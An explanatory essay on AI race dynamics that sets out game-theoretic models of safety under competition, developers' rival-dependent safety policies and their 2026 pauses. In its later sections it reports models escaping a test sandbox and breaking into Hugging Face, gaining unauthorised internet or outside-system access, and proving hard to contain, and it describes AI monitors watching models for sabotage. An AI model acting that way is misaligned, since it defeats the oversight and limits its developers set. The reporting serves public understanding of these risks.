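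The paper's more surprising result is that knowledge can be dangerous. The table gives the chance of disaster with two teams, calculated from the paper's formulas. A larger µ means that differences in capability matter more relative to cutting corners.

| Enmity and spread of capability | Teams know nobody's capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| e = 1, µ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
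| e = 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| e = 0.5, µ = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Complete ignorance is safest in every row, but it isn't realistic for frontier developers, who know a good deal about their own models. The practical choice is between the last two columns, and which is safer depends on enmity.

In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) study the same question for countries developing a dangerous military technology. Countries that learn about their rivals' capabilities may find that they are far apart and relax, or that they are close and cut safety drastically. On balance, openness about capabilities is less risky than secrecy, except when a small lead almost guarantees victory. In a summary of the work, *Information in Risky Technology Races*, they warn against putting too much weight on any single model, including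 their own.

### When a bigger lead is more dangerous

In the 2013 model, a losing team can't do any harm. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models a race between two states in which the state that is behind can deploy a risky technology early and cause a disaster itself.

Suppose, with the earlier payoffs, that a developer is sure to lose if it waits. If it releases a half-tested model now, it has a 40% chance of winning, a 20% chance of disaster and a 40% chance of losing anyway. Waiting has a payoff of 1 − e, and releasing now has an expected payoff of 0.4 + 0.4(1 − e), so the developer releases now if e is above one third. For a weaker developer with a 10% chance of winning and the same chance of disaster, e would have to be above two thirds.

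A follower with little chance of winning usually gives up, but a capable and hostile one may take the risk of racing. If that follower caught up, it would understand the technology better and could compete with less risk. Stafford and colleagues therefore find that a close race can be safer than one with a clear leader when enmity is high and the follower is fairly capable, but is more dangerous otherwise.

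Some experimental evidence suggests that falling behind makes people reckless. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development without knowing how long the race would last. Their opponent's behavior and the fear of falling behind, not just their own appetite for risk, led them to choose unsafe development. A company has much more to lose than participants in a short game, but its board might well feel the same fear.

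A lead over Moonshot or DeepSeek gives an American developer time but no control over what those companies release. If they become more desperate as they fall behind, a longer lead helps less.

### Races in which developers can slow down

Two economic models from 2026 treat development speed as a choice. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh let two firms develop at any speed from 0 to 1 while safety knowledge improves at a fixed speed g. A disaster can occur only when the more capable firm is ahead of safety knowledge. A firm's profits grow at rate α with its own capability and shrink at rate β with its rival's.

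The outcome depends on how dangerous racing is, measured by an effective hazard λ. If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms can't sustain a safe pace together. If λ is above (1 − g)α, racing at full speed forever isn't stable, because each firm would rather slow down for a while. Between these cutoffs, the firms can sustain either a safe pace or full-speed racing. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.

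In one example with a hazard of 0.9, both firms would be better off if both moved at a safe pace. But a leader that slows down against a rival that always races earns 0.3396 on the paper's scale, compared with 0.3448 if it races too. This 1.5% loss is enough to make racing the leader's better choice. Both firms stay in the worse outcome because each expects the other to race.

When firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model do pace themselves, the leader gives up its entire lead by waiting for the follower to catch up, and then both advance only as fast as safety knowledge does. If safety is too far behind, however, the leader would lose too much by waiting, so it races forever. A developer with a long lead may therefore use it for safety only if the safety work looks achievable in a reasonable time.

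Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, asks how much a month of delay must reduce risk before a developer will accept it. With N developers, the required monthly reduction in cumulative hazard (the monthly risk rates added together) is

Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

Here r is the monthly discount rate, κ is how strongly arriving early improves a developer's odds of winning the market, and π is the share of the industry's value that goes to the winner. With three developers, r = 0.25%, κ = 7.5% and π = 0.5, a developer deciding alone would need a reduction of about 8.3% to accept a month of delay. If the three decided together, they would need only 0.25%, because none of them would lose the market by waiting.

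In this scenario, the chance of catastrophe is 75% when all three developers race and 6% when they follow a common rule. If one developer slows to the common pace alone, the others slow only a little and the chance falls to 57%, which is about 27% of the improvement from the common rule. These figures are not forecasts, because Gan took the 75% from someone else's scenario and chose κ so that racing developers would spend half of their compute on research. The comparison still shows how little one careful company might achieve, even if it gave up nearly all its speed.

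More developers make restraint harder here too. The required reduction is 5.0% a month with two developers and 10.6% with four. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a model in which the industry has a fixed pool of resources. Splitting the pool among more firms moves resources from safety to speed. Above a certain number, firms race towards artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most mental work) even though reaching it has a negative expected value for them.

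Gan also considers the opposite of a moat, where every developer publishes its discoveries immediately. Nobody could get ahead, so each developer would slow to the coordinated pace without any agreement. In practice, developers publish late and leave things out, and what they publish also reaches foreign rivals, which the model doesn't include. But the result suggests that developers might be careful either because one has an unassailable lead or because no lead is possible, and that the short, contestable leads of 2026 may be less safe than either.

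### When cheaper safety helps

In the 2013 model, reducing the time, money or performance that a developer gives up by taking precautions always helps. Suppose full precautions take 15 months and the leader is three months ahead, so D is 0.2. If better tools cut the time to five months and the lead stays the same, D rises to 0.6. At full enmity, the leader's safety also rises from 0.2 to 0.6.

The model gives this result because the teams are all trying to build the same thing. Real developers can use safer methods to build something more powerful. Suppose a company accepts a 10% risk of disaster, and a new technique halves the risk at every level of capability. The company may then increase capability until the risk is back to 10%. If it was already building the most powerful system it could, it can't do this, so the risk falls to 5%.

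Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* calls the first response risk compensation. It concludes, counterintuitively, that a small improvement in safety may help most when companies are reckless, because they are already at their technical limit. If companies are holding back out of caution, only a large improvement is sure to reduce the risk. Stafford and colleagues find that a partial improvement can even increase total risk, by making states willing to deploy something they had avoided. Modeling Cooperation thinks a net increase is highly unlikely in practice.

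Gan's calculations fall between these cases. When safety research becomes 25% more productive, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63% if developers kept their pace, but they speed up, so it falls only to 66%. For the larger productivity improvements Gan tried, faster racing cancelled between 26% and 34% of the safety benefit. If that is roughly right, safety research is still worth doing in a race, but its benefits are smaller than laboratory results suggest.

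Cheaper compute could also increase or reduce risk. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, let developers divide compute between performance and safety. The odds of avoiding a disaster rise with safety compute to the power α, performance rises with its own compute to the power β, and each gain in performance makes safety harder to a degree θ. Doubling both kinds of compute multiplies the odds of safety by

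2^(α − θβ).

With α = β = 0.5, that is 1.19 if θ is 0.5 and 0.84 if θ is 1.5. Expensive compute therefore makes identical developers safer only if θ exceeds α/β, meaning that a larger budget would increase the danger from better models by more than the extra safety work would reduce it. Nobody has measured θ for frontier models.

Jensen and colleagues also tested the effect of giving one developer cheaper compute than the rest, a moat whose size they could vary. A very large advantage makes disaster unlikely, because rivals can no longer compete and the favored developer is free to be careful. A small advantage can increase the risk, because the rival neglects safety to keep up, and this can happen even when the favored developer is somewhat more worried about safety than its rival. Jensen and colleagues checked these results numerically across many settings but did not prove them.

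If this is right, it is dangerous to assume that what holds for a secure monopolist also holds for a company that is ten weeks ahead. Slightly improving a careful developer's position might only make its competitors less careful.

### A lead as a time budget

A developer deciding whether to delay a model needs its lead in days:

time left = lead − delay − margin for error about rivals.

This is more cautious than the D/e rule, because it assumes that a follower will overtake whenever it can. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has proposed waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The best open-weight model was 93 days behind the closed frontier on 3 December 2026, so a 90-day wait would leave three days of that lead, even with no margin for error. The table subtracts an illustrative margin of 30 days from several leads measured earlier.

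| Lead | Days | Left after a 60-day wait | Left after a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over open-weight models, six-month estimate | 180 | 90 | 60 |
| Over the best open-weight model, 3 December | 93 | 3 | −27 |
| Anthropic over Google, November | 70 | −20 | −50 |
| OpenAI over Anthropic, June | 47 | −43 | −73 |

Whether a developer can wait without losing its lead depends on who else has to wait. If a law made every American developer pause for 90 days, they would keep their places relative to one another and lose ground only to developers outside the law's reach, so the first two rows would apply. The last two rows would apply to a company that waited alone, and it would probably lose first place.

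Public figures are also unreliable for closed rivals because developers may keep their best models internal. A leader's true lead is its public lead, plus the time it has kept its best model internal, minus the time its rival has kept its own internal. If Anthropic is 70 days ahead in public and has kept a better model internal for 60 days, but Google has kept an equally improved one internal for 100, the true lead is 30 days. Anthropic knows the first two numbers but has to guess the third. A 30-day margin is therefore small, and a nervous developer might reasonably set aside its whole lead as a margin.

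A follower can also speed up. If AI-run research doubled its pace, it could cover a 93-day gap in about 47 days.

The effect of testing on a developer's lead also depends on which work stops. If a developer holds each finished model for 60 days of testing while it trains the next, every release comes 60 days late, but the delay doesn't grow. If it stops work on the next model for 60 days each time, it loses another 60 days with every generation. A six-month lead would be gone after three models unless the developer rebuilt it. Amodei's proposal is closer to the second case because it would keep a new model from being used in research on its successor, although people and older models could continue that research.

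### What money can buy

Money can shorten some precautions. If a developer can split a 90-day testing program into three equal parts and run them at once, with three times the staff and computing, the tests take 30 days and leave 63 days of a 93-day lead. Money can't speed up other precautions, such as observing how a model behaves over two months of limited use.

Profits can also pay for the delay itself. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about $184 million a day. If a new model would raise that by a fifth, holding it back would cost $2.2 billion over 60 days and $3.3 billion over 90. Even the larger sum is less than 3% of the $131 billion Anthropic had on hand in October, so it could afford one such delay, and probably several. If it kept delaying, it would lose its lead long before it ran out of cash.

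However, a $2.2 billion loss of revenue is about four times Anthropic's operating loss for that quarter, and investors who expect rapid growth might react badly. Anthropic also has to pay about $70.7 billion for computing by September 2027, whether or not it releases anything. These fixed bills make each week of delay more worrying, particularly for a company that needs to raise more money. Google's advertising income protects it from this pressure, but not from the fear of being overtaken.

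### Whether customers pay for safety

If buyers preferred safer models, the added sales would cover the cost of precautions, and the race would be less of a problem. Jensen and colleagues represent this case with a low or negative θ. Their example is self-driving cars, which people are unlikely to buy unless they are both safe and capable.

Business customers value some kinds of safety. A bank will pay more for a model that doesn't leak its records or delete its files, for the same reason it will pay more for one that makes fewer mistakes. But when a model refuses to help a stranger attack a hospital, the hospital benefits and the bank gains almost nothing. The bank also can't easily tell whether a developer's internal models are under control.

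Kimi K3 attracted enormous attention despite its poor safeguards, which shows how small the commercial penalty for them can be. Anthropic's reputation for safety may have helped it succeed with businesses, but nobody can tell how much, because its models were also among the most capable.

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) argues that markets, liability law and regulation can all reward responsible development, but each may fall short. Markets reward safety only if customers can recognise a safe product, and customers have little reason to look for one when the harm falls on other people. Liability law could make the developer pay for that harm, but not for a catastrophe too large for the company to cover.

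### Leading in order to be safe

The usual argument for a careful company to race is that somebody will build powerful AI anyway. Anthropic has made this argument openly, calling its development of a technology it considers dangerous "a calculated bet" in a passage quoted by Lawfare. It would rather have safety-focused developers at the frontier than leave the frontier to others. A company at the frontier can study the most dangerous models directly, and governments are more likely to listen to its advice.

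Critics doubt that the race would happen anyway. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which is mainly about powerful nations, argues that racing makes opponents more likely to race, and that supporters of racing underestimate the risks, overestimate what the winner gains and neglect the alternatives. Companies seem to respond to rivals in a similar way, as OpenAI did when Gemini 3 overtook it. If every developer believes that it would be the most responsible leader, all of them can speed up for the sake of safety and end up in the same order, with less time for safety work.

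The 2013 model can be used to estimate roughly how safe a newcomer must be for its entry to reduce the chance of disaster. With full enmity and µ = 1, adding a third team to a race between two reduces the average lead from 1/3 to 1/4 and raises the chance of disaster from 67% to 75%. If each team wins a third of the time, and the other two still run a 75% risk when they win, the newcomer's risk when it wins would have to be below 50% to bring the overall chance under 67%. But the newcomer can't stay that safe unless it has an unusually large lead, because a rival would take less care and overtake it.

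Defenders of Anthropic can reply that this leaves out most of what a careful company does. It may discover techniques that everyone adopts, train people who later work elsewhere, or support laws that its competitors oppose. They can also say that other teams would have taken its place. These points are reasonable, but nobody can test whether the others would have moved more slowly over the last five years without Anthropic.

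The argument also assumes that a company with a lead will pause development and use that lead. A leader always has a reason to delay the pause, since a bigger lead would make it safer. It may also want the benefits of more capable AI. Jensen and colleagues concede that even a huge advantage might not produce safety if a developer values advanced AI for its own sake and not only for beating its rivals. AI-run research strengthens the temptation to delay, because extra months of development might produce far more progress than they used to.

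### The danger of a secure leader

In all of these models, the only disaster is an accident. The outcome counts as a success if the winner's AI does what the winner asks, whatever that is. But a company or government that was years ahead, with systems that could outthink and outhack everyone else's, might use them to avoid regulation, ruin competitors or take political power.

A long lead also weakens the people who might object. Staff and customers have nowhere equally good to go, and outside experts have no comparable model with which to check the leader's claims. Secrecy adds to the problem, as Anthropic's redactions in METR's assessment showed. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that racing between the United States and China encourages secrecy, which makes it harder for the public to debate the risks.

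One reply, also part of the case for a governance window, is that a government can supervise one company more easily than ten. This is true only if the government can understand and overrule the company, which becomes harder as the company's lead grows. Such supervision also doesn't stop a government that wants to misuse the technology.

Fear of a dominant winner raises enmity (e), because the more a winner could do to the losers, the worse losing is. A leader that is 0.5 ahead of its rival can be completely safe when e is 0.5. If the rival comes to fear that it will lose everything, e rises to 1 and the leader's safety falls to 0.5, although its lead hasn't changed. A larger moat can therefore undo some of its own safety benefit unless the leader can convince others that they will be all right if it wins.

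### Lowering the stakes instead

Cooperation raises D/e by reducing enmity, e. OpenAI's charter, published in 2018, promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI did, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start assisting it. In the model, a follower that sincerely makes this promise has an enmity of 0, and the leader can be completely safe with almost no lead. But the follower decides whether the leader qualifies, and it can easily decide that the leader doesn't when the two companies are weeks apart and distrust each other's judgement.

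Sharing the gains could help for the same reason. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) uses the 2013 model to analyse windfall clauses, in which developers promise in advance to give away part of any extraordinary profits. If the promise reduced e from 1 to 0.4, a lead of 0.2 would support a safety level of 0.5 instead of 0.2, the same level as a lead of 0.5 would support with e at 1. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes another bargain, in which the follower gives up one dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. This requires the leader to be far enough ahead to have discoveries worth sharing.

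According to Askell and colleagues, developers are more likely to cooperate if they trust one another, expect to gain from joint restraint and fear the result if everyone defects. It also helps if a company loses little when others break the agreement and gains little by breaking it first. These last two conditions are hard to meet in a race with a short lead and a huge prize.

The models from 2026 differ on whether developers could keep an agreement without a law. Gan finds that a voluntary pledge on speed would not hold, because each company could gain by breaking it. Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint can last if the danger is great enough. The results differ mainly because Gan's developers choose a research share once and keep it, while Fudenberg and Koh's can respond when they see a rival speed up. The second assumption is closer to how companies behave, but only if they can see when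 a rival speeds up.

Unreleased models make an agreement to slow down harder to sustain because they can hide a firm's progress. Suppose two firms agree to develop at half speed, but one secretly continues at full speed. If its rival finds out after four months, the cheating firm is two months ahead, and it keeps that lead even if the rival then races too. If the rival finds out after two weeks, the lead is only one week. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that independent evaluators working inside the companies could make restraint easier to sustain. Their earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), also finds that a firm gains little by refusing to slow down if it is detected quickly.

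Fudenberg and Koh's result is compatible with the 2013 finding that information is dangerous, because developers use information differently in the two models. Armstrong and colleagues' teams have no agreement to protect, so they cut corners when they learn how close their rivals are. Fudenberg and Koh's firms use the same knowledge to catch rivals that break an agreement. Publishing everyone's capabilities without an agreement could therefore make a close race more dangerous.

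Pressure for an agreement has also come from outside the companies. In a September letter on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on frontier developers to work together to prevent a catastrophe. Critics of government intervention reply that such intervention could mainly protect the companies already in front. A few rich developers might benefit from an agreement to slow down, especially if it also kept newcomers out. Gan suggests treating limits on the pace of research differently from agreements on prices or output, but warns that exempting even those limits from competition law might do harm.

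## What developers have done with their safety commitments

Anthropic's safety policy now makes the company's caution depend on its lead over rivals, much as the racing models would predict. If Anthropic is well ahead of everyone else, it promises to delay dangerous models until it can argue that they are safe, but it makes no such promise if a careless rival is close behind. OpenAI, Google and Meta also take their rivals into account in their policies. Yet in 2026 developers stopped work or held models back several times, sometimes when they had no clear lead.

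### Promises that depend on rivals

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023, defining levels of capability and the precautions each would require. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic committed to pausing development and release if it couldn't put the next level's precautions in place in time. PC Gamer quotes the original wording: the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models". The pledge was less absolute than many readers thought, because Anthropic could revise the policy and had warned that it might if other developers made no similar promises.

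On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced its *Responsible Scaling Policy* with a complete rewrite, version 3.0. Since then, the policy has separated the precautions Anthropic expects to take whatever its rivals do from more ambitious ones that it recommends to the whole industry. The 8 July version of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says of these recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argues that if careful developers stopped development while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones could no longer do useful safety research. An executive quoted by Semafor said it made no sense to make such promises alone "if competitors are blazing ahead".

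Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, welcomed the honesty but thought Anthropic was "basically giving up on hard commitments". In April, Anthropic clarified that it could still pause whenever it thought it should. That is a weaker assurance than the old one, because any company can do that.

Anthropic still promises to delay in two cases, both involving "highly capable" models. It defines these as models that could replace all its researchers and engineers at a competitive cost, or that have plausibly helped to double the pace of AI progress. In the first case, Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is about to get one. It will then delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer believes it has "a significant lead". In the second, Anthropic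 has strong evidence that every competitor near that level can make a strong safety argument of its own. It will then match or exceed their precautions, and delay until it does.

One close rival that fails to meet the standard is enough to release Anthropic from both promises. If each close rival has an 80% chance of meeting it, independently of the others, the chance that they all do is 80% with one rival, 64% with two and 41% with four. A barrier to entry that kept the number of close rivals small would therefore make Anthropic's promises more likely to bind.

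These conditions could soon matter, because Anthropic has warned investors that it may be close to this threshold. In November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 held the record on Epoch AI's index, but a record on a public index is not clear evidence that nobody else will soon have such a model, particularly when OpenAI had shared first place a month earlier. Anthropic also gives no figure for a significant lead, so it would decide for itself whether its obligation applied. Whatever its rivals do, it has promised to take some steps at this threshold, including ambitious security research, comprehensive logs of its AI development and a risk report reviewed by at least one outside expert, but none of these requires it to stop.

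The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* bases its requirements on what a model can do. It requires OpenAI to sufficiently reduce the risks of a model with High capability before releasing it. If a model reaches the Critical level, OpenAI must also have safeguards in place during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. An internal group recommends the safeguards, and OpenAI's leadership can reject its advice.

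In the same update, OpenAI added an escape clause, writing that "we may adjust our requirements" if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Before doing so, OpenAI would have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, judge that it wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause. The duty to announce an adjustment is a useful check, because a company would be more reluctant to make one if it had to admit it publicly. But a rival doesn't have to be ahead of OpenAI to trigger the clause. A strong open-weight model with poor safeguards, such as Kimi K3, could do so if OpenAI considered it a high-risk frontier system.

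Google DeepMind first published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. In the February 2025 version, it presented its precautions as recommendations for the whole industry and said that its own adoption of them might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. Meta's framework, published the same month, reserves its highest risk rating for models that would uniquely enable a catastrophic attack, so a Meta model would not qualify if a rival had already released one with the same ability.

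Safety commitments that depend on what rivals do can reinforce one another or fail together. If every leading developer is careful, Anthropic has to match the others and OpenAI has no grounds to loosen its requirements. If one releases a dangerous model with weak safeguards, OpenAI may loosen them, and Anthropic is no longer obliged to wait.

### Models held back and work stopped

Because of Claude Mythos Preview's hacking ability, Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations in April 2026, so that they could secure their software. On 9 June it publicly released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of trend at exploiting software flaws, though its practical advantage at finding them was unclear.

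Anthropic probably gave up first place among public models by holding back Mythos Preview. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro on 23 April, and on Epoch's scores Anthropic had no public model as good until Fable 5 came out seven weeks later. If Mythos Preview was about as capable as Fable 5, Anthropic had reached that level first but let OpenAI take the public lead. The delay didn't visibly hurt sales, since Anthropic's revenue more than doubled that quarter. Anthropic also had a reason besides safety to wait, as it said Mythos Preview was very expensive to run and that it was trying to make the model more efficient before any general release.

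OpenAI's pauses began after an accident in July, when its models escaped from a sandbox (an isolated environment for running untrusted programs) during testing and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters on any work that let them execute code or use tools with internet access. On 7 August, it said it could not rule out that its next model, Astra, had Critical hacking ability. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required.

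On 18 August, OpenAI reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had halted reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run and many experiments with Astra were still on hold, though work on other models used most of the freed chips. OpenAI wrote that the stricter security had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

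Part of that loss recurs every year. OpenAI began using other AI systems to watch its strongest models for signs of theft, sabotage or unauthorised access, and expected staff to pause the activity if they could not dismiss a serious alert within 30 minutes. It estimated that this monitoring takes about 20% as much computing as the work it monitors. If OpenAI monitored everything and had no spare chips, it would have 1/1.2, or 83%, as much computing left for research. Under Greenblatt's formula for the pace of research, progress would fall to 0.83^0.45, or about 92%, of its former rate. OpenAI would lose about a month of progress each year, more than in its two pauses combined. The true loss is probably smaller because OpenAI doesn't monitor everything.

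On 14 August, Anthropic published a 186-page risk report and said a pause was unnecessary as long as it followed the safeguards described there, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Its own models had also gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests. By 2 September it had paused some training, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026). It was still releasing models, and on 1 September it launched new versions of Fable and Mythos to answer complaints about cost, data sharing and excessive refusals, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). The same day, OpenAI said it would soon release Astra, with its strongest hacking abilities limited at first to trusted testers.

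OpenAI's second pause was broader. After a research model had gained limited access to the internet, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models on 20 September. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reported that the company would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". During the pause, which ended on 1 October, OpenAI also postponed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, but Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" because of concerns about unauthorised behavior. OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, that it now trains frontier models without live internet access and can stop a job's output within 35 seconds.

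| Precaution in 2026 | Length | What rivals did | Was the developer ahead? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic restricts Mythos Preview | About two months from April | OpenAI released GPT-5.5 | Yes, at exploiting software flaws |
| OpenAI halts some reinforcement learning | Two weeks, by mid-August | Anthropic said it needed no pause | Not clearly |
| OpenAI slows Astra | About a month from 7 August | Anthropic released Fable 5.1 | Not clearly |
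| OpenAI halts training and testing of its best models | 11 days from 20 September | Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 the same month | Roughly level with Anthropic |

OpenAI later wrote that the September pause came "at a real competitive cost" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). Outsiders can't easily measure how much the pause hurt OpenAI's competitive position. In October, GPT-6 Astra shared first place on Epoch's index with Claude Opus 5.5, but OpenAI had released Astra before the pause. Anthropic took first place alone in November, and nobody outside the companies knows whether 11 more days of training would have let OpenAI prevent that.

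OpenAI was also short of computing power. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that heavy use of Astra had led the company to stop accepting new customers for its $200 ChatGPT plan. A company loses less by delaying its next product when it already has more customers than it can serve.

Developers also keep models internal for other reasons. In its August report, Anthropic described an unreleased "Model 2", which its staff used heavily for coding and generating data. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic called the model one of many exploratory versions it never meant to sell. Anthropic gave up some possible revenue by not releasing Model 2, but its research still benefited from the model.

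Early in 2026, Anthropic refused Pentagon terms that it considered unsafe. The Defense Department then cut its use of Claude and labelled the company a supply chain risk. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) reports that, hours later, OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks. OpenAI says it shares many of Anthropic's concerns. Because the government could change suppliers within a day, Anthropic lost a customer but its refusal did not keep AI out of that work.

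### Pressure to loosen

Some changes to safety policies have come at convenient moments. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the security standard for its more dangerous models so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. Eight days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model it applied that standard to. Anthropic argued that the few employees able to steal a model didn't much affect the risk. That may be right, but the argument would have been more convincing if Anthropic had made it well before a launch.

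In October 2024, Anthropic had also dropped a commitment to protect its less dangerous models against distillation, because none of them had reached a harmful level. By 2026 it was calling distillation a threat. The July 2026 version narrowed the threshold for AI-run research. Anthropic would not count the threshold as crossed if AI tools were dramatically speeding up research but something else was keeping overall progress steady. Anthropic said it wanted the threshold to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement, which is reasonable, but the change also makes the threshold harder to reach.

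OpenAI has also softened the promise in its 2018 charter to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that was about to win the race, and to help it instead. The principles OpenAI published in April 2026 replace the charter, according to BeInCrypto's *OpenAI Warns Superintelligence Could Concentrate Power Without Decentralization*. In the principles, OpenAI says it expects periods when it will need to work with governments and other developers to solve serious problems before going further, but it no longer describes a situation in which it would stop competing.

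In other cases a company kept a promise late. xAI published a draft safety framework in February 2025 and promised to finish it within three months, but took until August. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published the model's first safety documentation about three weeks later. Both companies had signed public commitments on AI safety at a summit in Seoul in 2024. These delays caused no known harm, but they suggest that a published deadline does little to constrain a company when its product is ready and competitors are close.

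Safety staff have also been leaving or moving. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, though OpenAI says the team still exists (Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*). Several of OpenAI's senior safety staff left around the same time. A researcher who resigned from Anthropic, whom Fortune (2026) identified as Marks, said that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors, and that employees in more senior roles were more worried.

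Anthropic told investors in its prospectus how much depends on automating its research, which would make it harder for the company to justify a long pause that its rivals didn't join.

On 24 November, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies reportedly had models far more powerful than their public ones, which had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought they could fix the problem, while others wanted training to stop. Employees were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. OpenAI said its new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold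 back.

The account depends on unnamed employees, who may not represent their colleagues, but it fits what the companies have said publicly. In August, Altman said OpenAI's unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment", meaning they sometimes pursued goals their developers didn't intend. If both leading companies hold back their best models for safety reasons, neither loses much ground to the other, and the public is safer from misuse. But if both keep using those models to build the next ones, the internal risks and the race continue.

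### Whether leaders promise more

If a secure lead makes developers careful, those with the largest leads should make the firmest safety commitments. The table compares the main developers in late 2026.

| Developer | Position | Main source of money | Who controls it | Commitments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | First on Epoch's index in November | Customers and investors | A board, most of which a trust can appoint | Promises delay only with a lead or careful rivals |
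| OpenAI | Shared first place in October | Customers and investors | A non-profit foundation | May relax after a rival's risky release |
| Google | Eight points behind Anthropic in November | Advertising and cloud | Its founders hold most votes | May depend on what others adopt |
| Meta | Third on Artificial Analysis's list in September | Advertising | Mark Zuckerberg holds most votes | Highest rating covers only unique dangers |
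| xAI | Fourth on the same list | SpaceX | Elon Musk | Finished its framework late |
| Chinese open-weight developers | About six months behind | Investors and parent companies | Founders or parent companies, under Chinese law | Few public ones, and no way to recall weights |

Anthropic and OpenAI have the most detailed policies and have stopped the most work, while the followers at the bottom of the table have promised the least. That seems to support the theory. But Google and Meta could withstand delays more easily than anyone, and their commitments are no firmer, so money from another business doesn't seem to be enough to make a company promise more.

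Anthropic's history doesn't fit the theory. It made its strictest pledge in September 2023, when OpenAI's GPT-4 was halfway through its 352 days at the top of Epoch's index. It dropped the pledge in February 2026, when its own Claude Opus 4.6 was among the best models available. Most likely, the promise to stop at a dangerous level of capability was easy to keep while models were far from that level and became harder to keep as they got closer.

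OpenAI's history fits the theory better, though perhaps by coincidence. It published its escape clause on 15 April 2025, during the only three weeks between September 2024 and November 2025 when Google led Epoch's index. But OpenAI must have been drafting the update for more than three weeks, and the release of DeepSeek-R1 in January may have worried it more than Google's brief lead did.

The pauses are a better test than the policies because developers had to give something up to make them. Anthropic, which had the clearest lead in a specific skill, held back a model for about two months. OpenAI, which was roughly level with its closest rival, paused for 14 days and 11 days. This is consistent with a lead affecting how long a developer will wait, though four cases can't establish it. A lead doesn't seem to determine whether a developer pauses. OpenAI stopped because its models had broken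 into another company's systems and then reached the internet again.

Several other differences between developers could explain the pattern. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly over safety, so they might have made strong promises whatever the company's competitive position. Anthropic also has a trust that can request outside reviews of the company's risk reports and must approve the reviewers, which makes some promises harder to ignore. Meta and xAI each have one person who can overrule nearly everyone else.

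California now requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them, and European rules set similar duties. OpenAI published a separate governance framework in May 2026 to show how it would comply. But a company that can be punished for breaking a specific promise has a reason to make vaguer ones. According to ZURB, a lawyer made this point to TechCrunch about promises that turn into deceptive marketing. California's fines go up to $1 million per violation, an amount Anthropic earned every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. Lawsuits and damage to a company's reputation are a bigger worry because they could cost far more.

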